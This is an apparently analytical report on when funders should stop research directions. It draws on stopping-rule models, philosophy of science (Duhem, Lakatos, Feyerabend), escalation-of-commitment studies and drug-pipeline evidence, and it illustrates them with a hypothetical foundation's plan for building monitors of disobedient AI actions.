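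*Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, a follow-up by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, explains the logic with two stages. Suppose each stage costs 10 and the expected benefit of completing both is 15. A funder who commits to both at the start expects to lose 5. Now suppose the first stage will raise or lower the expected benefit by 20, with equal chances. If the expected benefit falls, the funder cancels, having lost 10. If it rises, the funder pays another 10 for an expected 35. The first stage is therefore worth −10 + ½ × 25, or 2.5, so the funder should pay for it even though there is an even chance of cancelling.

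For many small stages, Roberts and Weitzman derived an exact rule. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected final benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how much the remaining work could change the estimate. Continue as long as

C < E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is its average over the cases where it is at least μ. With no uncertainty, the rule reduces to comparing benefit with cost. If σ is more than about 1.25 times C, it can pay to continue even when the expected benefit is negative before counting any costs. For C = 10 and σ = 20, the funder should go on unless μ is below about −10.

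A long-shot project with a poor average forecast can be worth taking to its next stage even if it isn't worth committing to finish. This only works if someone actually cancels the project when the news is bad. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four possible stopping points do nearly as well as continuous review.

The rule suits directions with partial results, where each stage shifts the estimate a little. It assumes that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman adopted this assumption because it gives a neat formula. They saw no gross objection to it, but allowed that this might be because little was known about how research reduces uncertainty. The rule also excludes sudden breakthroughs, which are the only kind of success in the constant-rate model. A funder whose team would get its results all at once should use the threshold c/(rV) instead.

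### Groups that watch each other fail

All these rules describe a single decision-maker, but in alignment several groups often work on the same direction and can learn from each other's published failures. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) showed that such groups do too little research in total, at least when each bases its decisions only on the current shared belief.

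In the model, each researcher chooses between safe work, which yields a known amount, and a risky direction, which yields nothing until a breakthrough and then yields a lot for ever. Everyone sees everyone's results. An earlier working paper of the same title, by Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), gives formulas for the point at which researchers should stop, in terms of how likely they think it is that the direction is tractable. Suppose safe work yields 1 a year, a solved direction yields 5, and the success rate and the discount rate are both 2% a year. A researcher working alone should stop when the probability of tractability falls to 11%. Five who cooperate should stop at 4%, because a breakthrough by any of them benefits all five. Starting from 50%, the lone researcher would stop after 104 years without a breakthrough, and the five would stop after a combined 159 researcher-years.

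Five self-interested researchers fall short of the efficient total of 159 researcher-years. Near the end, each gives up a full year of safer work to do a year of risky work but gets only a fifth of the benefit, so she would rather let the others do it. If all five behave alike, they stop when their belief falls to 11%, as a single researcher would, and their combined effort is at most 104 researcher-years. Adding more researchers doesn't raise that limit. They also work more and more slowly as the belief approaches the cut-off. Cripps and colleagues found that researchers who take turns, in ever smaller instalments, can get close to the efficient total, but still too slowly.

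Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) studied two players of unequal ability in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* and found that the total was again the same in every equilibrium of this kind, though the speed differed. The result is less robust when a breakthrough leaves something to discover. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) describes an "encouragement effect", in which a pioneer's extra work can bring others back to the direction, and she benefits from their later findings. This can keep her working past the point where she would have stopped alone.

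When five groups have left a research direction, their decisions to leave aren't independent, because all five drew on the same failures. A funder supporting all five might also have been right to continue, because groups that each count only their own benefit stop too early.

Secrecy causes the opposite waste by keeping researchers on a direction for too long. If the five researchers in the example saw only their own results, each would need 104 failed years to reach 11%, and together they could spend 520 researcher-years on a direction when only 159 were justified.

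### Deadlines

So far, a solution has been worth the same whenever it comes. If it is worthless after a certain date, what counts is the chance of finding it in time. For a team that can put in D more researcher-years before the deadline, and whose present belief is p, that chance is

p × (1 − e^(−rD)).

A slow direction that is probably sound (p = 0.9, r = 0.002) can be a worse choice than a fast one that probably isn't (p = 0.3, r = 0.02), even if solving either would be equally valuable. With unlimited time, the slow direction has a 90% chance of success and the fast one 30%. With 60 researcher-years left, the slow direction has a 10% chance and the fast one 21%. A team that must commit to one is better off choosing the fast direction if it has less than about 200 researcher-years.

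A team that can switch should start with the fast direction, because its next year of work is more likely to succeed, and move to the slow one after about 73 failures. If the deadline arrives before then, the team never tries the slow direction, even though everyone agrees that it would probably succeed eventually. MIRI used this kind of argument when it cited a deadline as a reason for moving on, and the argument doesn't require believing that a direction is unsound.

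In the constant-rate model, a deadline doesn't change the threshold c/(rV), because a year of work that is worth its cost is still worth it if it is the last. Deadlines do reduce the value of work that produces results only after long preparation, such as building a tool or a theory. The time needed to put a solution into use also shortens D. A ten-person team whose solution would need three years to reach deployed systems loses 30 of its 60 researcher-years, and the fast direction's chance falls from 21% to 14%.

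A deadline can also reverse the order of a search. If Weitzman's department had time for only one technology, it should choose alpha, because omega is the better first choice only when the department can fall back on alpha. Weitzman expected a binding time limit to favour less risky options in general, and suggested a high discount rate as a rough approximation of such a limit.

That substitute fits the case where nobody knows when the deadline will come. If the deadline has a constant chance d of arriving each year and m researchers work until it does, their chance of succeeding in time is p × mr / (mr + d). With ten researchers and d = 0.1, the slow direction has a 15% chance of success and the fast one 20%. The gap is narrower than with 60 researcher-years fixed in advance, because the deadline may be far off.

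### Pausing when a restart is costly

In the models of Gittins and of Keller and colleagues, a direction's prospects stay the same while nobody works on it, so ten years of neglect don't count as failure. But Weber points out that a team that leaves for steady work at a known return should never come back, since nothing will have changed.

Pausing makes sense if the team may return, either because the other directions turn out worse than expected or because something outside the team's control improves the old one. Mathematicians call projects that can change while idle "restless bandits", and *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* (Niño-Mora, 2010) introduces the methods for setting priorities among them.

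Restarting a direction also takes time, which Weber's version of the theorem does not account for. Once directions A and B have equal indices, following the theorem means switching between them almost continually. If every switch means months of relearning, the team should work in long spells and switch only when the gap between the indices is large enough to justify the lost time.

Suppose a team has stopped because its direction needs a tool that doesn't exist yet, and the tool has a 10% chance of appearing each year. Keeping one researcher on to maintain the code and expertise would take 10 researcher-years on average before the tool arrives. If rebuilding the team's knowledge from nothing would take 24 researcher-years, keeping that person on uses less labor. If the tool's yearly chance is only 2%, the wait would take 50 researcher-years on average, so it is better to close the project,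 write down what the team learned, and rebuild if the tool appears. Good notes reduce the work of rebuilding and make closing the project safer. If the direction would be worth less than 10 researcher-years even with the tool, the team should drop it in either case.

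## When attempts fail, is the approach wrong or the problem hard?

The rules of Gittins and Weitzman don't cover approaches whose prospects depend on each other, as approaches to one problem usually do. A monitor may have failed because the problem is harder than anyone thought, which makes the next kind of monitor less likely to work too, or because it was a bad idea, which has no bearing on the next. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, worked out what a researcher should do when she can't tell which is the case.

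### Wu's model

A researcher is trying to solve a problem. She starts with no approaches and can think of a new one at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and she knows what share are valid on average but not which ones. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a constant rate, while work on a flawed one never does. The rate is higher if the problem is easy than if it is hard, and she doesn't know whether it is easy or hard. At each moment she has one unit of effort, which she can split among her approaches. A solution is worth more to her the sooner it comes.

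A hard problem in this sense has as many valid approaches as an easy one, but they take longer to succeed. A researcher who has had no success may be using a flawed approach or a valid one that needs more time.

Suppose first that the researcher knows how hard the problem is. If half of all approaches are valid, and a valid one succeeds at a rate of 1 per unit of effort, then the probability she gives to an approach being valid falls from 50% to 27% after one failed unit, 12% after two and 5% after three. Wu proves that she should give each approach a fixed amount of effort, then think of a new one and never go back, because later approaches don't change her view of the ones she dropped, and each new idea is as promising as the last one was when it was new. The fixed amount is larger when new ideas are harder to come up with, and smaller when valid approaches succeed faster.

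A researcher who doesn't know how hard the problem is should return to approaches she has set aside. In one of Wu's examples, three-quarters of approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed at a rate of 2 if it is easy and 1 if it is hard. The researcher should work on her first approach for 1.06 units of time, then on a second for another 1.06. If neither has worked, she should split her effort between the two until time 2.25, and only then start a third.

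The researcher has reason to return to the first approach after the second fails, even though nobody has worked on it since she dropped it, because the second failure changes her estimate of it. By Wu's formulas, when she first drops it, she gives the problem a 60% chance of being hard and the approach a 41% chance of being valid. After the second approach also fails, these rise to 69% and 43%, because she now attributes more of the first failure to the problem's difficulty. Her expected rate of success on the first approach barely changes, from 0.518 to 0.516, because its higher chance of being valid is offset by the slower success of valid approaches on hard problems. The expected rate for a new approach falls from 1.05 to 0.98. A new approach is still faster, but she has to pay for it and its advantage has shrunk, so she should spend a little more time on the old ones first.

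Each time she has a new idea, she works on it until it has had as much effort as each of the other approaches, then works on all of them equally. The amount of effort each must receive before she looks for another keeps rising, but it never exceeds the amount that would be right if she knew the problem was hard.

If a hard problem can still be solved, the researcher never stops looking for new approaches, even if she would not have started had she known the problem was hard. The longer she works on a set of approaches without success, the surer she becomes that all of them are flawed. Because a flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, her belief that the problem is hard gradually returns to its initial level, at which she was willing to look for an approach.

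In this model, the researcher stops looking for new approaches only if hard problems are impossible, with a success rate of zero. Every failure then makes her more pessimistic about the problem, so she stops looking after a finite number of ideas. She still works on the old ideas forever, because effort has no downside for her.

Wu leaves out the cost of effort, which matters a great deal to a foundation that pays by the researcher-year. If effort costs money, the researcher may quit long before her belief drifts back, because the drift comes from long spells of work on approaches she already thinks are flawed. Wu also leaves out deadlines and the time it takes to relearn a dropped approach, and assumes that the researcher can always think of new ideas and that they all look equally promising. Wu notes that when some ideas look better than others, the researcher should try the best first.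 She may then return to old approaches even if she knows how hard the problem is, because her remaining new ideas keep getting worse.

### The same effort, spent in different ways

Wu's formula for the belief that a problem is hard, after K units of failed effort on each of N approaches, is

d × S_H^N / (d × S_H^N + (1 − d) × S_E^N),

where d is the belief at the start. S_H and S_E are the chances that a single approach fails for K units on a hard and an easy problem. Each equals 1 − v + v × e^(−λK), where v is the share of valid approaches and λ is the success rate for that kind of problem.

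Let v and d both be 0.5, and let the rates be 2 for an easy problem and 1 for a hard one. If the researcher spends ten units on one approach, the chance of failure is almost exactly 50% on either kind of problem, so her belief that the problem is hard stays at 0.50. If she spends one unit on each of ten approaches, each has a 68% chance of failing on a hard problem and a 57% chance on an easy one. The chance that all ten fail is 2.2% on a hard problem and 0.35% on an easy one, so ten failures raise her belief to 0.87. The constant-rate formula used earlier in this report depends only on total effort, so it gives the same result for both records.

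The table adds other ways of spending the effort, and a column for the case in which a hard problem is impossible.

| Work done without success | Belief that the problem is hard (rates 2 and 1) | Belief that it is impossible (rates 2 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 approach, 1 unit | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 1 approach, 10 units | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 approaches, 2 units each | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 10 approaches, 1 unit each | 0.87 | 0.997 |
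| 10 approaches, 10 units each | 0.50 | 0.999 |

In the middle column, the researcher's belief is the same after a hundred units of failed work as it was at the start. Failures across many approaches are evidence that the problem is slow to solve only while some of those approaches might still be valid. The figure of 0.87 isn't a reason to give up either, because after one unit of work on each of ten approaches, there is still a 92% chance that at least one is valid. She should go back to them. After ten units on each, that chance is about 0.02%, so she should drop all ten, but an eleventh looks as promising as the first did at the start.

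That last result should make us suspicious. If half of all approaches work, the chance of ten complete failures in a row is about one in a thousand, so most people would start to doubt that half work. Wu's researcher can't, because she takes the share as known. Suppose instead that 5% of approaches are valid if the problem is hard and 50% if it is easy. Exhausting one approach without success then raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 66%, and exhausting ten raises it to 99.8%. Wu extends the main result to problems like this, provided that the harder problem also calls for more patience with each approach.

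If a hard problem is one that few or no approaches can solve, more work on an exhausted approach adds no evidence that the problem is hard, while each new approach that fails roughly doubles the odds that it is. Total researcher-years are therefore a poor guide to whether a field's failures show that its problem is intractable. The number of distinct approaches that got a fair trial matters more.

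### Counting approaches that share an assumption

Wu treats approaches as valid or flawed independently of each other, but real approaches often aren't independent. Suppose the monitoring problem is equally likely to be solvable or impossible, and that if it is solvable, each fully developed monitor has a 50% chance of working. If the foundation's nine monitors were independent, the failure of all nine would raise the probability that the problem is impossible from 50% to 99.8%.

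Suppose that all nine monitors rely on the assumption that one layer of the network holds the information they need. If the problem is soluble, this assumption has a 62.5% chance of being true, and if it is true, each monitor has an 80% chance of working, so each still has a 50% chance overall. But a false assumption makes all nine fail, so the chance that they all fail on a soluble problem is 37.5% instead of 0.2%, and the probability that the problem is impossible rises only to 73%.

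The first failure alone would have raised the belief to 67%, so the other eight added six points. A tenth failure of the same kind would add almost nothing, but the failure of one monitor built on an unrelated assumption, with the same 50% chance of working, would raise the belief to 84%. One independent approach has a 50% chance of failing, and two have a 25% chance of both failing. The nine monitors had a 37.5% chance of all failing, so their failures are equivalent to those of about 1.4 independent approaches.

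Nobody knows these probabilities for a real direction. But a reviewer can list the assumptions each failed approach depended on, group the approaches that share a weak point, and count the groups. The count depends on how closely the reviewer looks, and people who want to end a direction will tend to find more groups than people who want to continue it. This question arises on a large scale with defences of neural networks against deliberately misleading inputs, because many of these defences resemble each other.

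Nobody may have noticed a shared assumption, either. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described such a case in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements disagreed, most famously for chlorine, which measured about 35.5. In Lakatos's account, Prout's followers blamed impure samples and tried to improve purification methods. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the theory was without foundation. The chemist Marignac accepted that Stas's experiments were exact but replied that the methods themselves might still be at fault.

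The trouble was that all the methods assumed chemistry can separate any two pure elements. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights of about 35 and 37, that behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Ernest Rutherford's school abandoned the assumption after 1910, as a by-product of a different line of research. A reviewer in 1900 could have counted many purification methods and decades of skilled work on them, but for judging Prout's idea they were all one approach. Lakatos admitted that he had tidied up the history. For example, Prout himself denied that there were any discrepancies to explain.

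### Duhem's problem

Stas and Marignac agreed that the measurements were accurate but disagreed about what they meant. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained such disputes by pointing out that a scientist never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from it, she also has to make assumptions about her instruments, her samples and the rest of the theory. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the test doesn't show which. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine later extended the point from physics to all our beliefs, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

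The thesis is about logic and leaves room for judgments of probability. Suppose a monitor will work if, and only if, its training labels are good and its method is right. The team is 90% sure of the labels and 60% sure of the method, and the two are independent. If the monitor fails, Bayes' rule gives an 87% chance that the method is wrong and a 22% chance that the labels are bad (the figures add up to more than 100% because both may be at fault). The part the team trusted less beforehand is more likely to have caused the failure.

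This only works for explanations that are already on the list. The nineteenth-century chemists never questioned whether chemistry could separate all elements. In effect, they gave the assumption that it could a probability of 1, which no evidence can lower under Bayes' rule. Wu's researcher is in a better position than any real one, because she has only two possible explanations and knows the prior probability of each. A foundation reviewing its failed monitors should keep some probability for an explanation that nobody has thought of yet, so it will take longer to conclude that the problem is hard than the formulas suggest.

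### Lakatos on research programmes

Lakatos thought scientists could judge a line of research by how it responds to failure. He called such a line a research programme, which is close to what this report calls an approach together with all its variants. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he called a programme progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if it predicts nothing new or its new predictions keep failing. A programme can be progressive even if every theory it produces is eventually refuted.

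Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom rapidly predicted new facts at first, but within about a decade his followers were patching it to fit results it had failed to predict. When its formula for the light that molecules emit turned out to be wrong, they replaced the term m² with m(m + 1), which matched the data but had no basis in the theory.

The same test applies to the monitors. Suppose the third monitor fails on long conversations, so the team trains the fourth on them. The fourth then fails on conversations in French, so the team trains the fifth on French. Each repair fixes the last failure but leads to no new predictions, so the work is degenerating. If the team had instead correctly predicted which kinds of conversation would defeat each monitor, it would be learning how the models work. All nine monitors fail in both cases, so a count of failures leaves out the most useful evidence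 about whether to continue.

Even so, Lakatos refused to say that scientists should abandon a degenerating programme. In his view, the only objective reason to reject one is a rival that explains everything the old programme got right and predicts more. He also wanted to shelter new programmes from powerful rivals for a while, because the theory that heat is the motion of particles lagged behind its competitor for decades before overtaking it in 1905. He denied that a programme has a natural point of exhaustion, because nobody can foresee what its members will think of next.

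Lakatos's rule is more helpful for deciding whether to drop an approach than whether to drop a problem. One monitoring method can replace another by doing everything it did and more. But a funder considering leaving the monitoring problem has to compare it with different problems, and work on those can't explain the successes of monitoring research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos probably didn't mean the rule to be absolute. He seems to have thought it reasonable to give up on Marxism, whose predictions had kept failing, even if nothing better replaced it.

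Lakatos's caution about when to quit looks wise, since one of his own verdicts was later reversed. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with him, argued that the research programme explaining IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen massively from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

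### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend attacked this position in the same volume by Lakatos and Musgrave. He argued that a standard like Lakatos's has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. Without one, the standard is "vacuous", because what looks like decline may be the start of a much longer advance, so nobody knows when to apply it. But any time limit is open to the objection that Lakatos raised against hasty rejection: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

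Lakatos answered that he was appraising research programmes, not giving advice. He held that researchers may continue with a degenerating programme as long as they admit it is doing badly. Feyerabend replied that a standard that never requires anyone to stop is hard to distinguish from having no standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in June 2026, calls the dilemma "very much, an open problem" for Lakatos's theory.

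Feyerabend's question has at least a partial answer for someone who is paying for the work. In the earlier example, with a success rate of 0.02 and a solution worth 1,000 researcher-years, the team should stop after about 147 failed researcher-years. Feyerabend is right that no single stopping point is the correct one, since the expected return from one more year is nearly equal to the effort spent. But after another hundred failures, the probability that the direction is sound is 0.7%, and the next researcher-year has an expected return of only 0.14 researcher-years, so many small extensions can add up to a large waste. The answer is only partial because it depends on the assumed success rate.

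Lakatos and Wu reach similar conclusions because neither considers what else the effort could be used for. A scientist with a secure post and no deadline loses little by keeping an old programme going, and it may recover. But a funder with a fixed budget can support that programme only by taking money from something else.

Later philosophers have distinguished the question of whether to believe a theory from that of whether to work on it, which they call the question of pursuit. Larry Laudan argued in the 1970s that a scientist can reasonably pursue a theory she doesn't accept if it has lately been solving problems faster than its rivals. By that standard, a two-year-old direction with three good results could deserve support ahead of a thirty-year-old one with fifty results but none in the last decade. The standard works badly for problems that yield no partial results, because their rate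 of progress is zero until someone solves them.

Researchers in a field also don't all have to make the same decision. Lakatos saw some value in a few people staying with an old programme after a rival appears, since the rival then has to match everything the old one can still achieve. If most of a direction's researchers leave and two or three stay, the field frees nearly all of the effort and keeps people who would notice if a hidden assumption turned out to be false.

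## How do research managers decide to stop?

Few research managers calculate a success rate or a stopping threshold. Most rely on procedures that force a decision at set times. These procedures come largely from product development, drug testing and military research, where people can usually tell whether a project is working.

### Staged funding

Under staged funding, a manager releases money in instalments, and a committee reviews the project before each one. Companies often call these reviews gates. A typical committee screens the idea at the first gate, then decides whether to pay for development at the second and whether to launch at the third. Drug companies follow a similar sequence. Phase I trials mainly check safety in a small group, Phase II trials look for signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III trials test the benefit in many more patients.

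Deciding after each stage whether to continue suits work whose early stages are cheap and informative compared with the later ones. A drug company that cancels a project after Phase II, for example, saves the cost of Phase III. Open-ended theory has no such stages. The fifth year of work on what it means for a machine to have a goal costs about as much as the first, and it doesn't end with anything like a trial result. Reviewers are then likely to judge the work by how convincing the plan sounds or how many papers have come out, and a team that expects this will choose questions it can finish before the next review.

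### Milestones and kill criteria

A milestone is a result that a team promises by a certain date. A kill criterion is a result, or the lack of one by a certain date, that ends the project. Missing a milestone often leads only to a new date, so a list of milestones isn't a stopping rule.

Writing a kill criterion makes the team and the funder estimate, before either has a record to defend, how far a sound project should have got by a given date. Interpreting a failure with Bayes' rule requires this estimate. Kill criteria work well when the target is measurable and the test will still be relevant in two years, as with a battery that must store a given amount of energy per kilogram.

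In theoretical work, a team can miss a milestone because it discovered that the question was badly posed, which is progress, or meet one by proving a theorem under assumptions that make it useless. A criterion can allow for this by accepting either of two results, such as a definition that handles four agreed test cases or an argument that no definition of that kind can handle them, though someone still has to judge whether the argument is good.

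### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, who directed the US military research agency DARPA in the mid-1970s, expected anyone proposing a programme to answer these questions in plain language. What are you trying to do? How do people do it today, and what limits them? What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work? Who cares? What are the risks, how much will it cost and how long will it take? What midterm and final "exams" will check for success?

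Most of the Heilmeier questions help a funder decide whether to start a programme. Only the one about mid-term and final exams helps decide when to stop, and only if someone has also decided what happens when a team fails an exam. The questions suit programmes that aim to beat a known method by a known margin. A researcher trying to work out what it would mean for an AI system to know something can say what she is trying to do and who cares, but she can't describe her new approach in advance because finding it is the research. Her honest estimate of the time needed might range from five to 50,000 researcher-years, so a funder who insists on a single figure will get a made-up one.

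### The hardest part first

Astro Teller, who runs X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, tells his teams to imagine that they must train a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He says they should start with the monkey, because anyone can build a pedestal, and a finished one makes the project look further along than it is.

Suppose a project needs two components, each taking 10 researcher-years, and the team will quit if either fails. One has a 90% chance of working and the other 20%. Starting with the hard one takes 12 researcher-years on average (10 + 0.2 × 10), and starting with the easy one takes 19. The advice to start with the hard component can fail when that component also takes much more work. If it takes 100 researcher-years, starting with it takes 102 on average, while starting with the easy one takes 100. Average effort is lowest when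 the team starts with the component that has the highest chance of failure per researcher-year.

Starting with the hardest part suits engineering projects that divide into separate parts. In theoretical research, people often can't tell which part is hardest until they have solved some of the others, and easier results may supply the tools for the hard one. In alignment, the hardest part may concern systems that nobody has built yet.

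### Do people persist too long?

In escalation of commitment, people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested this on 240 business students. In an imagined company, some students chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and the others learned that another manager had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave the most to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

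Later attempts to reproduce the result have been less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) ran the experiment in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. People gave more to divisions that had done well, and the study found no detectable effect of who made the first choice. The replication left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first decision in writing, which may have strengthened their attachment to it.

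*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed the original more closely with 400 people and reported partial support. Participants gave a failing division an average of $8.4 million if they had chosen it and $7.0 million if someone else had. But they also gave more to their own choice when it had succeeded ($11.5 million against $9.0 million), perhaps simply because they thought it was the better division. These averages show that people favoured their own choices, but not that failure strengthened the preference.

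Other research helps explain why real managers might still stop late. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated people who kept going after an investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who quit. When there had been no earlier investment, the ratings reversed. A manager who cares about her reputation can therefore have a selfish reason to continue even if she judges the project's prospects accurately. In a laboratory experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that participants escalated at first but later withdrew, and that they escalated less when other investments were available.

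Evidence supports some remedies. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several and found that making bad outcomes less threatening to the person deciding was among the most effective. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, studied a working organisation and found conditional support for having one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it. Lowering the risk that the project would fail did not help.

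### Evidence from drug development

Drug companies' decisions are better evidence than role-play because they involve real money and later trials show whether a drug was worth advancing. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing large, established companies with small ones that had never successfully developed a drug.

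The small companies were more likely than the large ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of those drugs went on to Phase III. If the small companies had advanced more drugs because their drugs were better, their Phase II results should have been at least as good. The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to abandon it, at their shareholders' expense, while managers with several drugs in development drop weak ones more readily.

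The comparison can't rule out other differences between the two groups, such as the quality of their early trials. The managers might also have good reasons for part of the gap. A large company that stops a drug can move its staff to another one, whereas a company with a single drug may have to close. A research group founded on one idea is in much the same position as the single-drug company, so a funder should expect its advice to lean towards continuing.

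BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) reports that from 2005 to 2010 AstraZeneca brought more compounds than average into late-stage development, where they failed more often than average. The company tried to correct this with stricter rules. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviews its projects from those years and derives five criteria: the right target in the body, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. AstraZeneca adopted the criteria in 2011. According to The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018), the share of its compounds that got through to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

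The company measured its own improvement without a comparison group. A compound that finished Phase III by 2016 had probably started development before the criteria existed, so the criteria could have affected only its later stages. BioCentury also noted that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and called novel biology the more informative test. Most alignment research is closer to novel biology than to work on well-established targets.

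A success rate also doesn't count the drugs that a company wrongly dropped. Suppose 100 compounds include 10 that would work. A company that takes all 100 forward has a success rate of 10%. If it takes only 20, including five of the good ones, its success rate rises to 25%, but it has half as many drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air*, a study of more than 3,000 American drug projects from 1980 to 1994, treats the choice of which compounds to take forward as central to any comparison between companies. It notes that firms consider expected profit as well as whether a compound looks likely to work.

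### Projects stopped too early

In December 2011 AstraZeneca halted development of olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, because a mid-stage trial suggested that it would not help patients live longer. Further analysis showed that the drug delayed the cancer's return much more in women with mutations in the BRCA genes. The company restarted development in 2013, and American regulators approved olaparib for some of these women in December 2014. The trial had measured the average effect on a mixed group of patients. Similarly, a monitor's average score across models can hide the fact that it works well on one kind of model.

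Nobody knows how often managers wrongly abandon projects. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, cite rates of 40% to over 80% in some industries for continued projects that then failed, and note that wrongly abandoned projects are harder to count. An abandoned project produces no evidence that it would have succeeded, unless a competitor tries something similar. Laboratory studies can't detect wrongful abandonment either when their scenarios make stopping the right answer.

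Managers react when they learn that they stopped a project that could have succeeded. Nickel and colleagues asked 126 managers to advise on whether to launch an airbag sensor that would cost another €3 million and earn an estimated €250,000 a year, half of the company's minimum. Some first read that they had blocked an earlier product and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar one. Others read that they had approved a product that failed. The first group's willingness to fund the sensor was about 1.2 points higher on an 11-point scale. The effect was small to moderate, but it suggests that a manager's last mistake can influence a decision about an unrelated project.

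### Paying researchers to try more approaches

The reviews and criteria above govern whether a project continues. A funder also has to care about how a team spends its time between reviews, and Wu extended his model of problem-solving to cover this. In the extended model, a funder promises the researcher a share of a solution's value but can't base her pay on which approaches she works on. The researcher bears the cost of coming up with each new approach. Both want a solution as soon as possible.

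Wu proves that the researcher stays too long on each approach and tries too few. A new approach takes her as much effort as it would if she worked for herself, but she receives only part of the benefit. If her share is a quarter, she behaves as though each new approach took four times as much effort.

His formula for a problem of known difficulty shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all approaches are valid, a valid one succeeds at a rate of 1 per unit of time, the discount rate is 10%, and each new idea costs 5% of the value of a solution. A researcher who keeps the whole value should spend about 1.4 units on each approach. One who keeps half should spend 1.9, and one who keeps a quarter should spend 2.7. After ten units without success, the first researcher has tried eight approaches, the second six and the third four. The third has given her funder much weaker evidence about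 the problem for the same total effort.

Giving the researcher a larger share widens the search but leaves less for the funder, so the funder's best fixed share still produces too narrow a search. Wu also asks how the share should change over time. If both sides know how hard the problem is, the funder should promise more for an early solution and less for a late one, because an approach opened early improves the chance of success from then on. If they don't know, failures make the researcher pessimistic, and the funder may need to raise the researcher's share to keep new ideas coming. Together, these effects can make the best share rise and fall during a project. As long as a hard problem can still be solved, the share eventually declines towards the lowest level at which new approaches are worth the researcher's effort. Wu's solution leaves out contracts with deadlines, so it doesn't directly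 describe a three-year grant.

Most researchers earn a salary rather than a share of the reward for a solution, but switching approaches still sets many of them back, because they publish little during the months they spend learning a new method. A funder can make switching easier by funding a person or team instead of a named approach, and by paying for those months. Paying a bonus for every new approach would be riskier, since a team could collect nine bonuses for nine monitors that all depend on the same assumption.

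### A stopping rule for an invented project

Suppose the foundation with the nine failed monitors hires four new researchers in January 2027 to try again. It believes there is a two-thirds chance that the problem is solvable on this scale, and that if it is, any one approach has a 60% chance of being sound. The first approach therefore starts with a 40% chance of being sound. The researchers could do other useful work, so the foundation won't fund an approach whose chance is below 20%.

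| Date | Milestone | If the team misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Outside labellers finish a test set of 400 actions from each of three models that the team will not see. Half of the actions are disobedient, and two labellers agree on at least 90% of them. | Pause until the labels are good. If the models rarely disobey unless researchers stage it, pause until they do. |
| 31 December 2027 | The first monitor catches at least half of the disobedient actions of one unseen model and raises false alarms on at most 5% of the others. | Drop the approach and start one that doesn't share its main assumption. |
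| 30 September 2028 | A second monitor passes the same test on the second model. | Drop it and start a third approach, again with a different main assumption. |
| 30 June 2029 | A third monitor passes on the third model. | Close the project and publish the data, code and notes. |

The plan starts with checks of measurement and timing because they take little effort. Of the requirements for a usable monitor, the hardest is working on an unfamiliar model, so that comes next, before the others.

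Before work starts, the foundation and the team agree that a sound approach has an 80% chance of passing the test by its deadline and an unsound one 10%. If the first monitor fails, the probability that its approach is sound falls from 40% to 13%, below the threshold, so the team drops it. If it passes, the probability rises to 84%, and the foundation pays for three years of development instead of a second approach. With a harder test that a sound approach had only a 30% chance of passing and an unsound one 5%, failure would lower the probability only to 33%, and the foundation would have no reason to stop.

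Each failure also lowers the odds for the next approach. The second starts with a 31% chance of being sound, the third 22%, and a fourth would start with 14%. The foundation therefore closes the project after three failures, although it might have continued if the approaches had been cheaper or a solution more valuable.

Before each test, the team writes down which kinds of disobedient action it expects its monitor to miss. If the monitor fails but the predictions are right, the work is still progressive in Lakatos's sense, and the team can have another three months to try one repair.

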